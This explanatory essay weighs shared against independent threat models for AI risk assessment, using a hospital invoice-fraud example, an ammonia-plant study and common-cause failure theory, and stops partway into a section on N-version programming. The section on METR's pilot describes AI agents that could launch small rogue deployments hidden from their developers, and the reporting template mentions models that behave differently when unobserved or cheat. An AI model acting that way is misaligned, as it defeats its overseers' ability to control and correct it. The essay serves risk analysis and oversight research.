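# Common threat models for AI: comparable results and the risk of shared blind spots

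## What a threat model is and how far one can be shared

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm with or through an AI system, by what steps, and with what result. The practice comes from computer security and national security, where analysts write down how an attacker might proceed before they decide what to defend. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted it because they cannot test a new model for everything and must choose which dangerous abilities to look for before release. Many companies publish their choices in a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks they assess and what they do when a model reaches a given threshold.

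Developers could each write their own threat models or adopt common ones. Common threat models would make results easier to compare, but they might also lead every developer to overlook the same danger. The size of each effect depends a good deal on what developers share, which can range from a few defined terms to an entire test with a pass mark.

### What a threat model contains

Suppose a fraudster wants a hospital's accounts office to pay a supplier's invoice into the wrong bank account, and uses an AI chatbot to write the emails. The case is only mildly invented. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime. The simplest has an amateur attacker who diverts an invoice payment to a false account, with health care among the likely targets. A threat model of the hospital fraud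 would contain:

- an actor: one person with no special technical skill, a few hundred dollars and a few weeks to spend
- a capability: the chatbot writes fluent, well-informed business correspondence and keeps it up when the other side asks questions
- steps: find out which suppliers the hospital pays, write to the accounts office in one supplier's name, answer the clerk's queries, get the bank details changed, and move the money on before anyone notices
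- a target: the accounts office, and through it the hospital's budget
- a harm: the lost payment, and whatever the hospital then cannot buy
- assumptions: the fraudster can get round the chatbot's refusals, and the clerk does not telephone the supplier to confirm new bank details

A threat model's assumptions are easy to neglect, but they often determine its conclusion. If hospitals do telephone to confirm, better emails help the fraudster very little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, includes stating assumptions among the core components of threat modelling.

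A harm pathway is one chain of steps from an AI capability or behaviour to a harm. A threat model can contain several. The email exchange is one pathway to the hospital losing money, and a phone call imitating the supplier's voice is another.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat threat modelling as part of risk modelling, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks of its signatories. They define risk modelling as scenario building plus risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity. They reserve "threat modelling" for cases where an adversary intends the harm. They note that some sources use the term more broadly, and AI developers tend to as well, since they also test for harms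 that no human intends, such as a model deceiving the people in charge of it. Under either definition, a capability is only a source of risk, so the chatbot's fluency does no harm without a fraudster and an unwary clerk.

The estimation half can be quite simple arithmetic. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors to get the expected loss per year:

expected loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

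The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of each step, because every step has to work. Suppose, using invented figures for the hospital fraud, that 1,000 fraudsters each make 20 attempts a year. Half the attempts reach the right clerk, 40% of those win the clerk's trust, and 10% of those get the money out. The probability of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%, which means 400 successful frauds a year and, at $100,000 each, a yearly loss of $40 million. If a chatbot raises the trust step from 40% to 80%, the loss doubles. If it also lets each fraudster make twice as many attempts, the loss doubles again.

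### From the threat model to a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators usually proceed. They first work out how the AI system could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity), try to get the model to perform them, and act if it succeeds, for example by withholding release.

For the hospital fraud, an evaluator might ask fraud investigators where most amateurs fail. Suppose they answer that amateurs give themselves away when the clerk starts asking questions. The evaluator could then test that step alone, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a bottleneck assessment. Staff play the clerk, the AI plays the supplier, and evaluators count how often the clerk agrees to change the details. In a threat simulation, which covers more of the chain, volunteers with no background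 in fraud attempt the whole sequence against a mock accounts office, some with the chatbot and some without. The difference between their success rates is an estimate of how much the AI helps.

A low score on such a test is reassuring only if anyone who can do the dangerous thing can also do the proxy task, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. A fraudster who phones in the voice of the supplier's finance director doesn't need the patient email exchange, so a model could fail the email test and still help to empty the hospital's account.

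Sometimes no suitable test exists. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access. They estimated AI's contribution to all nine of their models, including the one for invoice fraud, from scores on two sets of technical hacking tasks, and they list the poor fit as a limitation.

### Degrees of sharing

Developers can share any part of this apparatus, and the parts differ in how much they settle.

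| What developers share | What this fixes in the hospital case | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Amateur" means the same skill, money and time everywhere | Whether to consider hospital fraud at all |
| Documentation format | Every write-up of the fraud has the same fields | Whether to write it up, and what to put in the fields |
| List of risks | Payment fraud is on every developer's list | Who commits it, against whom, by which steps |
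| Scenarios | An amateur posing as a supplier deceives the accounts office by email | How likely each step is, and how to test the AI's help |
| Numerical assumptions | 1,000 fraudsters, 20 attempts each, $100,000 per success | How to measure what its own model adds |
| Tests and thresholds | The same mock accounts office and the same success rate that triggers safeguards | Which extra tests to run |

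The least that developers can share is a vocabulary for describing threats. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) read the safety policies of twelve developers. One described its attacker as a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and a few described no attacker. Zhang proposes rating every actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The hospital fraudster would rate as "basic" in sophistication, "minimal" in money (under $1,000) and "deliberate" in time (a week to a month). Developers who use the tiers can still disagree about which threats matter, but Zhang argues that the tiers make the disagreement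 visible.

A common documentation format goes a little further. Organisations in cybersecurity already describe threats to one another in STIX, a machine-readable language, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes extending it to threats against AI systems. A template for harm pathways could include the elements that Touzet and colleagues ask for in a well-formed scenario: the initiating threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might hold or fail, and the final harm. If a developer left the barriers field empty in the hospital case, a reader would see at once that nobody had asked about the confirming telephone call.

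Developers who use a common list of risks start to share decisions about where to look. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) has nine domains and 52 threats, and includes a threat only if there is documented evidence for it. Invoice fraud by email would easily meet that condition, but a kind of fraud that nobody has yet committed could not. A developer who took such a list as complete would have no reason to look for that new kind of fraud.

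Common scenarios settle much more than that, because whoever writes them has to discard most of the possibilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses categories of actor, target and type of attack that yield 560 combinations, and the team's cybercrime study modelled nine. The team dropped implausible combinations and near-duplicates, and favoured attacks with a historical record. They concede that this biases the set towards familiar crimes, but think the bias may be justified over a twelve-month horizon.

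Sharing numerical assumptions would probably save the most labour. Murray and colleagues report that the estimates for a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question. The estimates are also uncertain. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the cybercrime models, they disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success. A developer who borrowed the final figures without the spread would treat them as more certain than the experts did.

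Common tests and thresholds leave the least room for differences between developers, provided they share more than the wording. Several companies' thresholds for cyber risk depend on whether AI gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each company must still judge what those words mean. A truly shared threshold for the hospital fraud would need a figure, for instance requiring stronger safeguards once the chatbot doubles the volunteers' success rate.

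Developers can skip steps in this order. For example, they can run the same benchmark without agreeing on a scenario, but then nobody can say which harm their comparable scores bear on.

Whether developers should standardise therefore depends on what they would share. Two results are comparable when a reader can take a difference between them as a difference in risk rather than in method. A shared vocabulary only helps the reader see why results are not comparable, while shared tests come much closer to making them so. The more developers share, the greater the risk that they all overlook the same threat. That risk is slight with a shared vocabulary, though not zero, since Zhang's tiers describe human misusers and leave out AI systems that cause harm unprompted. It becomes serious once developers share lists and scenarios. It is therefore consistent to want every developer to define "amateur"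 in the same way but no two of them to work from the same scenario.

### Blind spots, exclusions and wrong numbers

A blind spot is a harm pathway that an assessment leaves out without anyone having decided to leave it out. A developer has one if its staff never think of the telephone call in an imitated voice. Two other failings resemble a blind spot. In the first, staff discuss the call but exclude it, and record as their reason that their product only produces text. They may be wrong, but they have considered the risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would allow such an exclusion only where scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply, and only with a documented justification. In the second, staff include the call in their model but put its chance of success at 1% when the true figure is 5%.

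The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An outsider can read a recorded exclusion and object to it, and figures on actual losses can correct a bad estimate, but a blind spot leaves no entry in the file for an outsider to object to.

If an attacker can try several independent routes, with success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. Modellers normally add a "leak" term for routes that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not covered every route. In the hospital case, if the email route has a 2% chance of success and an unmodelled telephone route has a 5% chance, the true chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The expected loss is then $138 million a year instead of $40 million, and refining the 2% estimate would not reveal the difference.

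It is unclear how far anyone can rule out blind spots. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to defend a claim that they have covered every route to human misuse, if they can find whatever a malicious person could find. They think this claim is much harder to defend for AI systems that act on their own, since a system may find routes that people do not. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without fixed categories of risk. They say this might reveal, for example, that a model can take in very long documents and so can help with a dangerous task using material that was not in its training data.

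An exclusion can also become a blind spot when someone else adopts the threat model. Murray and colleagues know that their nine scenarios favour familiar crimes, and they name some of what is missing, such as AI agents that attack autonomous vehicles. A developer who adopted the scenarios but not the discussion of their limits would leave out the same attacks without having decided to.

### The two sides of the dispute

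People who favour common threat models argue that developers' results cannot be compared without them. If one developer tests the hospital fraud with a novice who has a weekend, and another with a practised swindler who has six months, nobody can tell from the results which AI model is more dangerous. Zhang compares this to measuring a change from a different zero each time. If both developers used the same actor, steps and test, a difference in results would point to a difference between the models. The few experts who understand both AI and payment fraud could do the analysis once instead of a dozen times, and regulators would only have to learn to read one kind of document. Part of the industry is already moving this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* includes shared understandings of threat models among its aims.

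Opponents of common threat models argue that if a dozen developers each think about the hospital separately, one of them may well think of the telephone call in an imitated voice, test for it and warn the others. If all twelve adopt the email scenario, they all miss the call, and their matching results look like strong evidence of safety. The opponents also fear that staff will fill in the form they are given and stop asking how else a fraudster might get at the money. Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss common threat models, but they doubt that evaluators can find every route to harm. This supports the objection, because the less complete the best available list is, the riskier it is for everyone to rely on it.

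## What common threat models offer: comparable results, less repeated work, easier oversight

Comparability carries most of the case for common threat models, so it needs a tighter definition. Write the result of an assessment as

result = f(M, T, S, E)

Test results for two AI models are comparable if the threat model, the test, its scoring and the elicitation are the same, or if they differ in a way whose effect someone has measured and can subtract. Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, extra tools, further training or repeated attempts. A reader can attribute a gap between the results to the AI models only if the results are comparable and the gap is bigger than chance would produce.

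### Comparable results

The argument from comparability runs as follows.

1. Regulators, customers and developers sometimes need to know which of two AI models is more dangerous.
2. Two assessments can tell them this only if the results are comparable.
3. Assessments that assume different attackers, steps or harms are not comparable.
4. Developers who adopt a common threat model will produce comparable results.

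Therefore developers should adopt a common threat model.

The hospital fraud example, with invented figures, shows why premise 3 is hard to reject. Developer A recruits people with no experience of fraud. Without AI, 2% of them get the money, and with A's chatbot 3% do. Developer B hires people who know the trade to play practised swindlers. They succeed 20% of the time without AI and 21% of the time with B's chatbot. Each developer finds a gain of one percentage point and reports "low risk". Now suppose somebody also tests A's chatbot with people who know the trade and B's chatbot with novices.

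| | Untrained attackers | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A's chatbot | 2% → 3% (reported) | 20% → 40% (not tested) |
| B's chatbot | 2% → 10% (not tested) | 20% → 21% (reported) |

A's chatbot writes excellent letters but gives no advice on how to use them, so only experienced swindlers gain much from it. B's chatbot teaches beginners what experienced swindlers already know. Neither chatbot deserves a "low" risk rating, and which is worse depends on how many beginners and experienced swindlers there are. A reader comparing the two original reports would conclude that the products were equally safe.

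Developers' real policies differ about as much as A and B do. Among those that Zhang collected, Amazon's describes the person who might misuse AI for chemical or biological weapons as someone who is not a subject-matter expert. Microsoft's includes people who already have a PhD-level education in a related field. Zhang draws a parallel with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six major agencies disagreed so much that the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The agencies' differing choices of what to rate accounted for 38% of the divergence. If the parallel holds, agreeing on what to assess would remove a good part of the disagreement and leave more than half of it. (Bank regulators had similar trouble with capital ratios that banks had calculated from their own models.)

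Premise 4 is the one that claims too much, because a common threat model fixes T but not E. Suppose A and B now agree on the untrained attacker, the mock accounts office and the scoring rule, which counts a case as a success if at least one of the chatbot's attempts gets the bank details changed. A allows 5 attempts per case and B allows 100. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A's chatbot has p = 5% and scores 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. B's chatbot has p = 1% and scores 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. B's chatbot therefore looks nearly three times as dangerous as A's, although it is only one-fifth as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

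Zhang raises this choice between 5 attempts and 100, and ties it to the attacker's time and money. A threat model that specified the attacker's budget would therefore also settle part of E, but not how skilfully the evaluators write their prompts or which tools they connect. So a common threat model is necessary for comparability, unless there is a known correction, but not sufficient.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

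Chemical engineers have measured how much the choice of method alone can change the result of a risk analysis. In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results. The teams had the same documents, the chance to visit the site and a shared list of questions and answers, so all the disagreement came from the analysts.

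They agreed reasonably well on what could go wrong. Their lists of accidents differed a lot in detail, but every team identified the most important ones. The numbers were another matter. Six teams estimated how often most or all of a set of common accidents would happen, and for some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. (The seventh team counted the independent failures that an accident would require and gave no frequencies.)

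Much of this spread came from mundane differences in assumptions and data. When analysing the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20. Teams also used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database, and only some counted valves and flanges. The organisers then fixed the pipe length, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

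| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After the teams agreed on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck comes loose from its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the spread in estimates generally fell to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the unloading arm. For the arm, one team had split the accident into four causes, found data for only one and guessed the rest. The truck tank also fits the conclusion badly, since its spread widened and one team's second estimate was about 600 times its first. Shared assumptions helped most where teams disagreed about plain facts about the plant, and did little where a team had to rely on judgement.

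The teams' estimates of the damage varied too, and the wording of the scenario mattered a lot. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke while the concrete wall around it held, and one team had 40% of the roof give way. In unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. When Lauridsen and colleagues graded the sources of uncertainty, only the definition of the scenario got the top grade. This is probably the best evidence that common threat models need more than a shared title. A title like "AI-assisted payment fraud" leaves as much room for interpretation as "catastrophic rupture" did.

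For the plant as a whole, the teams' estimates of how many people a once-in-100,000-years accident would affect ranged from 20 to 2,000. But the six teams that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. If the same is true of AI assessments, a regulator could trust a developer's ranking of its own risks more than a comparison of absolute risk levels between developers.

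*Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites*, a later paper on the project, traces part of the trouble to European practice, which had no harmonised definition of the scenarios that analysts had to consider. A follow-up project, ARAMIS, continued the work.

### What a reporting standard fixes

Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report their assumptions clearly, so that the authorities can trace them. A standard called STREAM does this for one kind of AI test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) that bear on chemical and biological weapons, and it consists of questions to put to a developer's published report on a model. They include:

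- Which threat model is the test relevant to, and what score would rule the dangerous capability in or out?
- How many items does the test have, and how did the graders score them?
- Which version of the AI model did the evaluators test, with which safeguards switched on, and how did they elicit its abilities?
- How uncertain is the score, and how many times did they run the test?
- How did humans do on the same test, and who were they?
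- What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and how long did staff have to interpret the results before release?

A developer who follows STREAM has to write down the formula's T, S and E, which can prevent bad comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who did not know this might compare OpenAI's score with another company's score on the original test and attribute the gap to the models.

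STREAM does not require T, S and E to be the same for everyone. McCaslin and colleagues say it concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the interpretation of the risk. Two developers could both earn full marks while one tests help for novices with 5 attempts and the other tests help for experts with 100. Their results would not be comparable, but a reader would see why and might be able to work out a correction. Developers should not publish details that might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

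### One threat model applied to four companies

A single assessor can go further than a reporting standard by putting the same question to several developers. The evaluation non-profit METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The question was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

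Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). The evidence on the agents' abilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval.

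METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR deliberately limited the pilot to the risk from AI agents that act against their developers' wishes inside the company, which excluded misuse by customers or criminals. It assessed companies over a period rather than individual models at release so that it could repeat the exercise, and it tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. The pilot is therefore best suited to comparisons over time. If METR asks the same question again and finds that agents can sustain a larger rogue deployment, that will show that something in the industry has changed.

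The public cannot use the pilot to compare the four companies. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor important to the conclusions. METR discloses all this and attributes it partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

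So METR's staff were probably better placed than anyone else outside the companies to judge which company carried the most risk, but the public report doesn't include that judgment. A common threat model makes a comparison possible, but publishing that comparison requires an assessor that doesn't need the companies' consent.

### Less repeated work

The argument about labour has a different shape.

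1. Some tests of a harm pathway are too slow or demanding for every developer to run.
2. Developers who share a threat model need an answer to the same question.
3. An answer that researchers obtain with some AI models, at one time, holds well enough for others.

Therefore one study can serve many developers.

A 2025 laboratory trial is the best case to test this on. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in which to work on five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless materials instead of dangerous ones. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI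 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the groups did not differ meaningfully. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks.

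Premise 1 is sound. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. Money was a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who could run such a study, since good benchmarks cost similar sums. Developers' own efforts look small by comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies that had reported a controlled trial of its own. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan on paper.

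Pooling also increases statistical power. If six developers had each run a sixth of the trial, each would have had about 13 people per group. At the success rate Hong and colleagues observed, each internet group would have averaged less than one success, too few to learn anything from.

The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio (a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics) and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run it. The funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The Frontier Model Forum has also supported shared benchmarks. Its *Latest from the FMF* describes a set of 322 virology questions that is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

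Forecasters and researchers are the clearest cases of people relying on the trial. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk converged once respondents had seen the results and one another's forecasts. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites the trial for the gap between what AI models know and what novices achieve in a laboratory, and mentions its limited statistical power. No developer appears to have publicly cited the trial as grounds for releasing a model, so on the public record it has so far saved developers less work than it might.

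Premise 3 is the most likely reason. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results cover models that developers have long since replaced. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks, which developers can run on every new model in between. METR argues that this approach would be tolerable only where a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. It would not work for a model that anyone can download.

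Another limit is that, according to METR, the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. The trial also can't show how much AI helps a team of experts design something new, which METR expects to be much harder to study. Results for novices can also vary with the test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biological tasks on a computer instead of at a bench, and those with AI outperformed experts as well as novices with the internet. Although the two studies considered much the same type of attacker, a developer might draw different conclusions from them because the tests differed.

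Saving labour can also make results less comparable. Participants in the AI group could use any model from the three companies and switch between them, so the trial produced one combined figure for all three. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, but its effect would be included in the same combined figure. To find out whether one company's model helps more than another's, researchers would need a separate group for each, and with completion rates near 5% the groups would have to be very large.

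Some repetition is useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot on nearly the same question that Hong and colleagues studied. A second team working independently adds confidence if it reaches the same answer, and may have found a mistake if it doesn't. Repetition is wasteful when it does neither, as when a dozen companies each recruit too few volunteers to learn anything.

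### Easier oversight

California's legislature has already accepted part of the argument about oversight. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, contains the finding, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient. The finding calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The reasoning behind such a demand can be set out like this:

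1. A regulator or auditor has much less staff time than the developers it oversees.
2. Reports that use the same threat models and the same headings take less time to read and to compare.
3. Differences between such reports reflect differences in risk, or in the care that developers take.

Therefore uniform reports let an overseer find problems that it would otherwise miss.

The law itself leaves developers a lot of freedom over what to write. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a template to fill the gap. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The template covers AI models that a company uses internally, often before any public release, and it is meant to satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice at once. It has two threat models, an AI that misbehaves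 on its own initiative and an employee who abuses access, and takes means, motive and opportunity from METR as the headings for each. A shortened version looks like this:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Benchmark scores; share of the company's own coding tasks that the model can do | Behaviour when it seems unobserved; past incidents of cheating | Permissions; monitoring; security tests |
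| Malicious insider | How much more the model helps than public models do | Staff vetting; security violations | Number of people with access; logging of their use |

A developer would submit a report every three months, and a new safety argument within 14 days if any of the three factors got significantly worse. The developer could cite a recent costly study instead of repeating it, provided the results were still valid. It would send the details on insiders to the regulator in a confidential annex.

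The simplest way for a regulator to use a series of such reports is to track changes within one company. If the share of coding tasks that the company's model completes rises from 30% to 60% in two quarters while the monitoring section stays the same, the regulator has reason to ask whether the monitoring is still enough. This only requires each company to report the same way each time, even if other companies report differently.

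A regulator can also look for outliers. Delaney and colleagues want companies to set a deliberately low bar for reporting odd behaviour by their AI models. If three companies list dozens of incidents each and a fourth lists none, the fourth may have a better-behaved model, or it may not be looking for incidents. The regulator can't tell which from the report, but it knows which company to question. Delaney and colleagues also ask each company to explain why serious misbehaviour in any other developer's model would not occur in its own.

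Ranking companies is the hardest use, and premise 3 looks weak here. Companies can be ranked by their models' scores on a public benchmark if the elicitation was similar, but not by the share of coding tasks a model completes in the company's own code, because one company's code may be far messier than another's. Delaney and colleagues admit that even counting the tasks is difficult. Figures under the same heading can look comparable when they are not. Companies may also leave items out, which keeps reports short but gives the regulator fewer rows to compare. If a regulator published a league table from these reports, the rankings would partly reflect differences in how companies count.

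The template offers some protection against blind spots, because a common list makes missing evidence easy to see. Delaney and colleagues ask companies that omit a listed type of evidence to explain why it would be uninformative in their case, since otherwise nobody could tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They cite the example of METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR openly stated that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

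A shared template helps only with the threats it lists. Delaney and colleagues leave out harm from honest mistakes, such as faulty code that a model writes because the task is too hard for it, and they mostly leave out outside hackers. They give their reasons in footnotes. Every company that filled in the template without reading those footnotes would share both blind spots.

### Errors that comparison cannot reveal

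Suppose each developer's result is the true risk plus an error of its own plus an error c that all of them share, perhaps because the common threat model omits a route to harm:

result A = risk A + error A + c
result B = risk B + error B + c

Subtract one from the other and c disappears. That is what makes the results comparable, and it is also why no amount of comparing will reveal c, however large it is. (How often developers would share such an error is a question of probability, and has a theory of its own.)

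For the ammonia plant, for example, the spread of estimates for the 10-inch pipe shrank from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6 when the organisers told every team to assume 10 metres of pipe. They chose that length to make the calculations comparable, and the closer agreement was not evidence that the length was right. If the relevant length had been 900 metres, as two teams had first assumed, all five estimates for that pipe would have been about 90 times too low. Readers could at least have seen from the original disagreement that something was unsettled.

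Finding c takes evidence from outside the shared method. Modellers of ammonia clouds have some of this evidence. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise in 2021–2024 in which 21 groups ran their models on releases that earlier researchers had measured in the field, so the groups could check their results against those measurements. AI developers can seldom run such a check for a catastrophe. The trial by Hong and colleagues came closest. By early 2025 AI models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Most of the experts and forecasters who made predictions expected AI to help the trial's novices more than it did. METR cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. This one would understate them if, as METR thinks possible, many participants were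 slow to learn how to use AI well. If the trial's result is right, though, the comparable benchmark scores shared an error that made AI look more dangerous than it was, and it took a different kind of test to reveal it. If a shared threat model omitted a route to harm, the error would instead make AI look safer than it was.

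## Correlated blind spots and the theory of common-cause failure

Developers who each write their own threat model act as backups for one another, since one may notice what another overlooks. If a pump fails to start on one occasion in 100, two pumps should both fail on only one occasion in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. The second pump adds much less protection if the same flood can disable both pumps, or if the same technician has miscalibrated both.

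In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate safeguards fail from one shared cause. The counterpart among AI developers is a correlated blind spot, a harm pathway that developers leave out of their threat models together more often than they would by chance. If every developer leaves it out, the result is a joint miss.

### The beta factor

Engineers often model common causes by splitting each unit's failures in two. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike every unit at once, and the rest happen independently. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists impact, vibration, contaminants and improper maintenance among the typical shared causes. If each of n units fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is roughly

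βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For the pumps, with p = 0.01, this gives:

| β | Both of two pumps fail, per million occasions | All of three pumps fail, per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 2% | 296 | 201 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |

With no common causes, adding a third pump makes system failure a hundred times less likely. If 2% of each pump's failures come from shared causes (β = 2%), the third pump prevents only about a third of the remaining system failures, and at 10% it is hardly worth buying. This is because shared causes contribute βp to the probability of system failure however many pumps there are, where p is the probability that a single pump fails.

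Engineers in industry habitually use a β of 2%, according to *Typical Common Cause?*, an article on industrial safety systems. The article traces typical practice to an annex of the international standard IEC 61508, which has engineers score their system against checklists of safeguards and look up β from the total. It warns that people used to 2% may be surprised by the values in *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on such methods, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

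The beta factor is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out that it assumes a common cause disables every unit in the group. This assumption suits a common threat model quite well, since developers who adopt the model without additions inherit all its omissions, as if β were 100%. It suits developers who work separately less well, because three of them might share an omission that nine others avoid. The beta factor also doesn't explain why people who never speak to one another make the same mistake, and software engineers had to work out the explanation.

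### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

A spare copy of a program does not protect against a mistake in the code, because both copies contain it. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the computer runs all of them and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one case in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three cases in a million.

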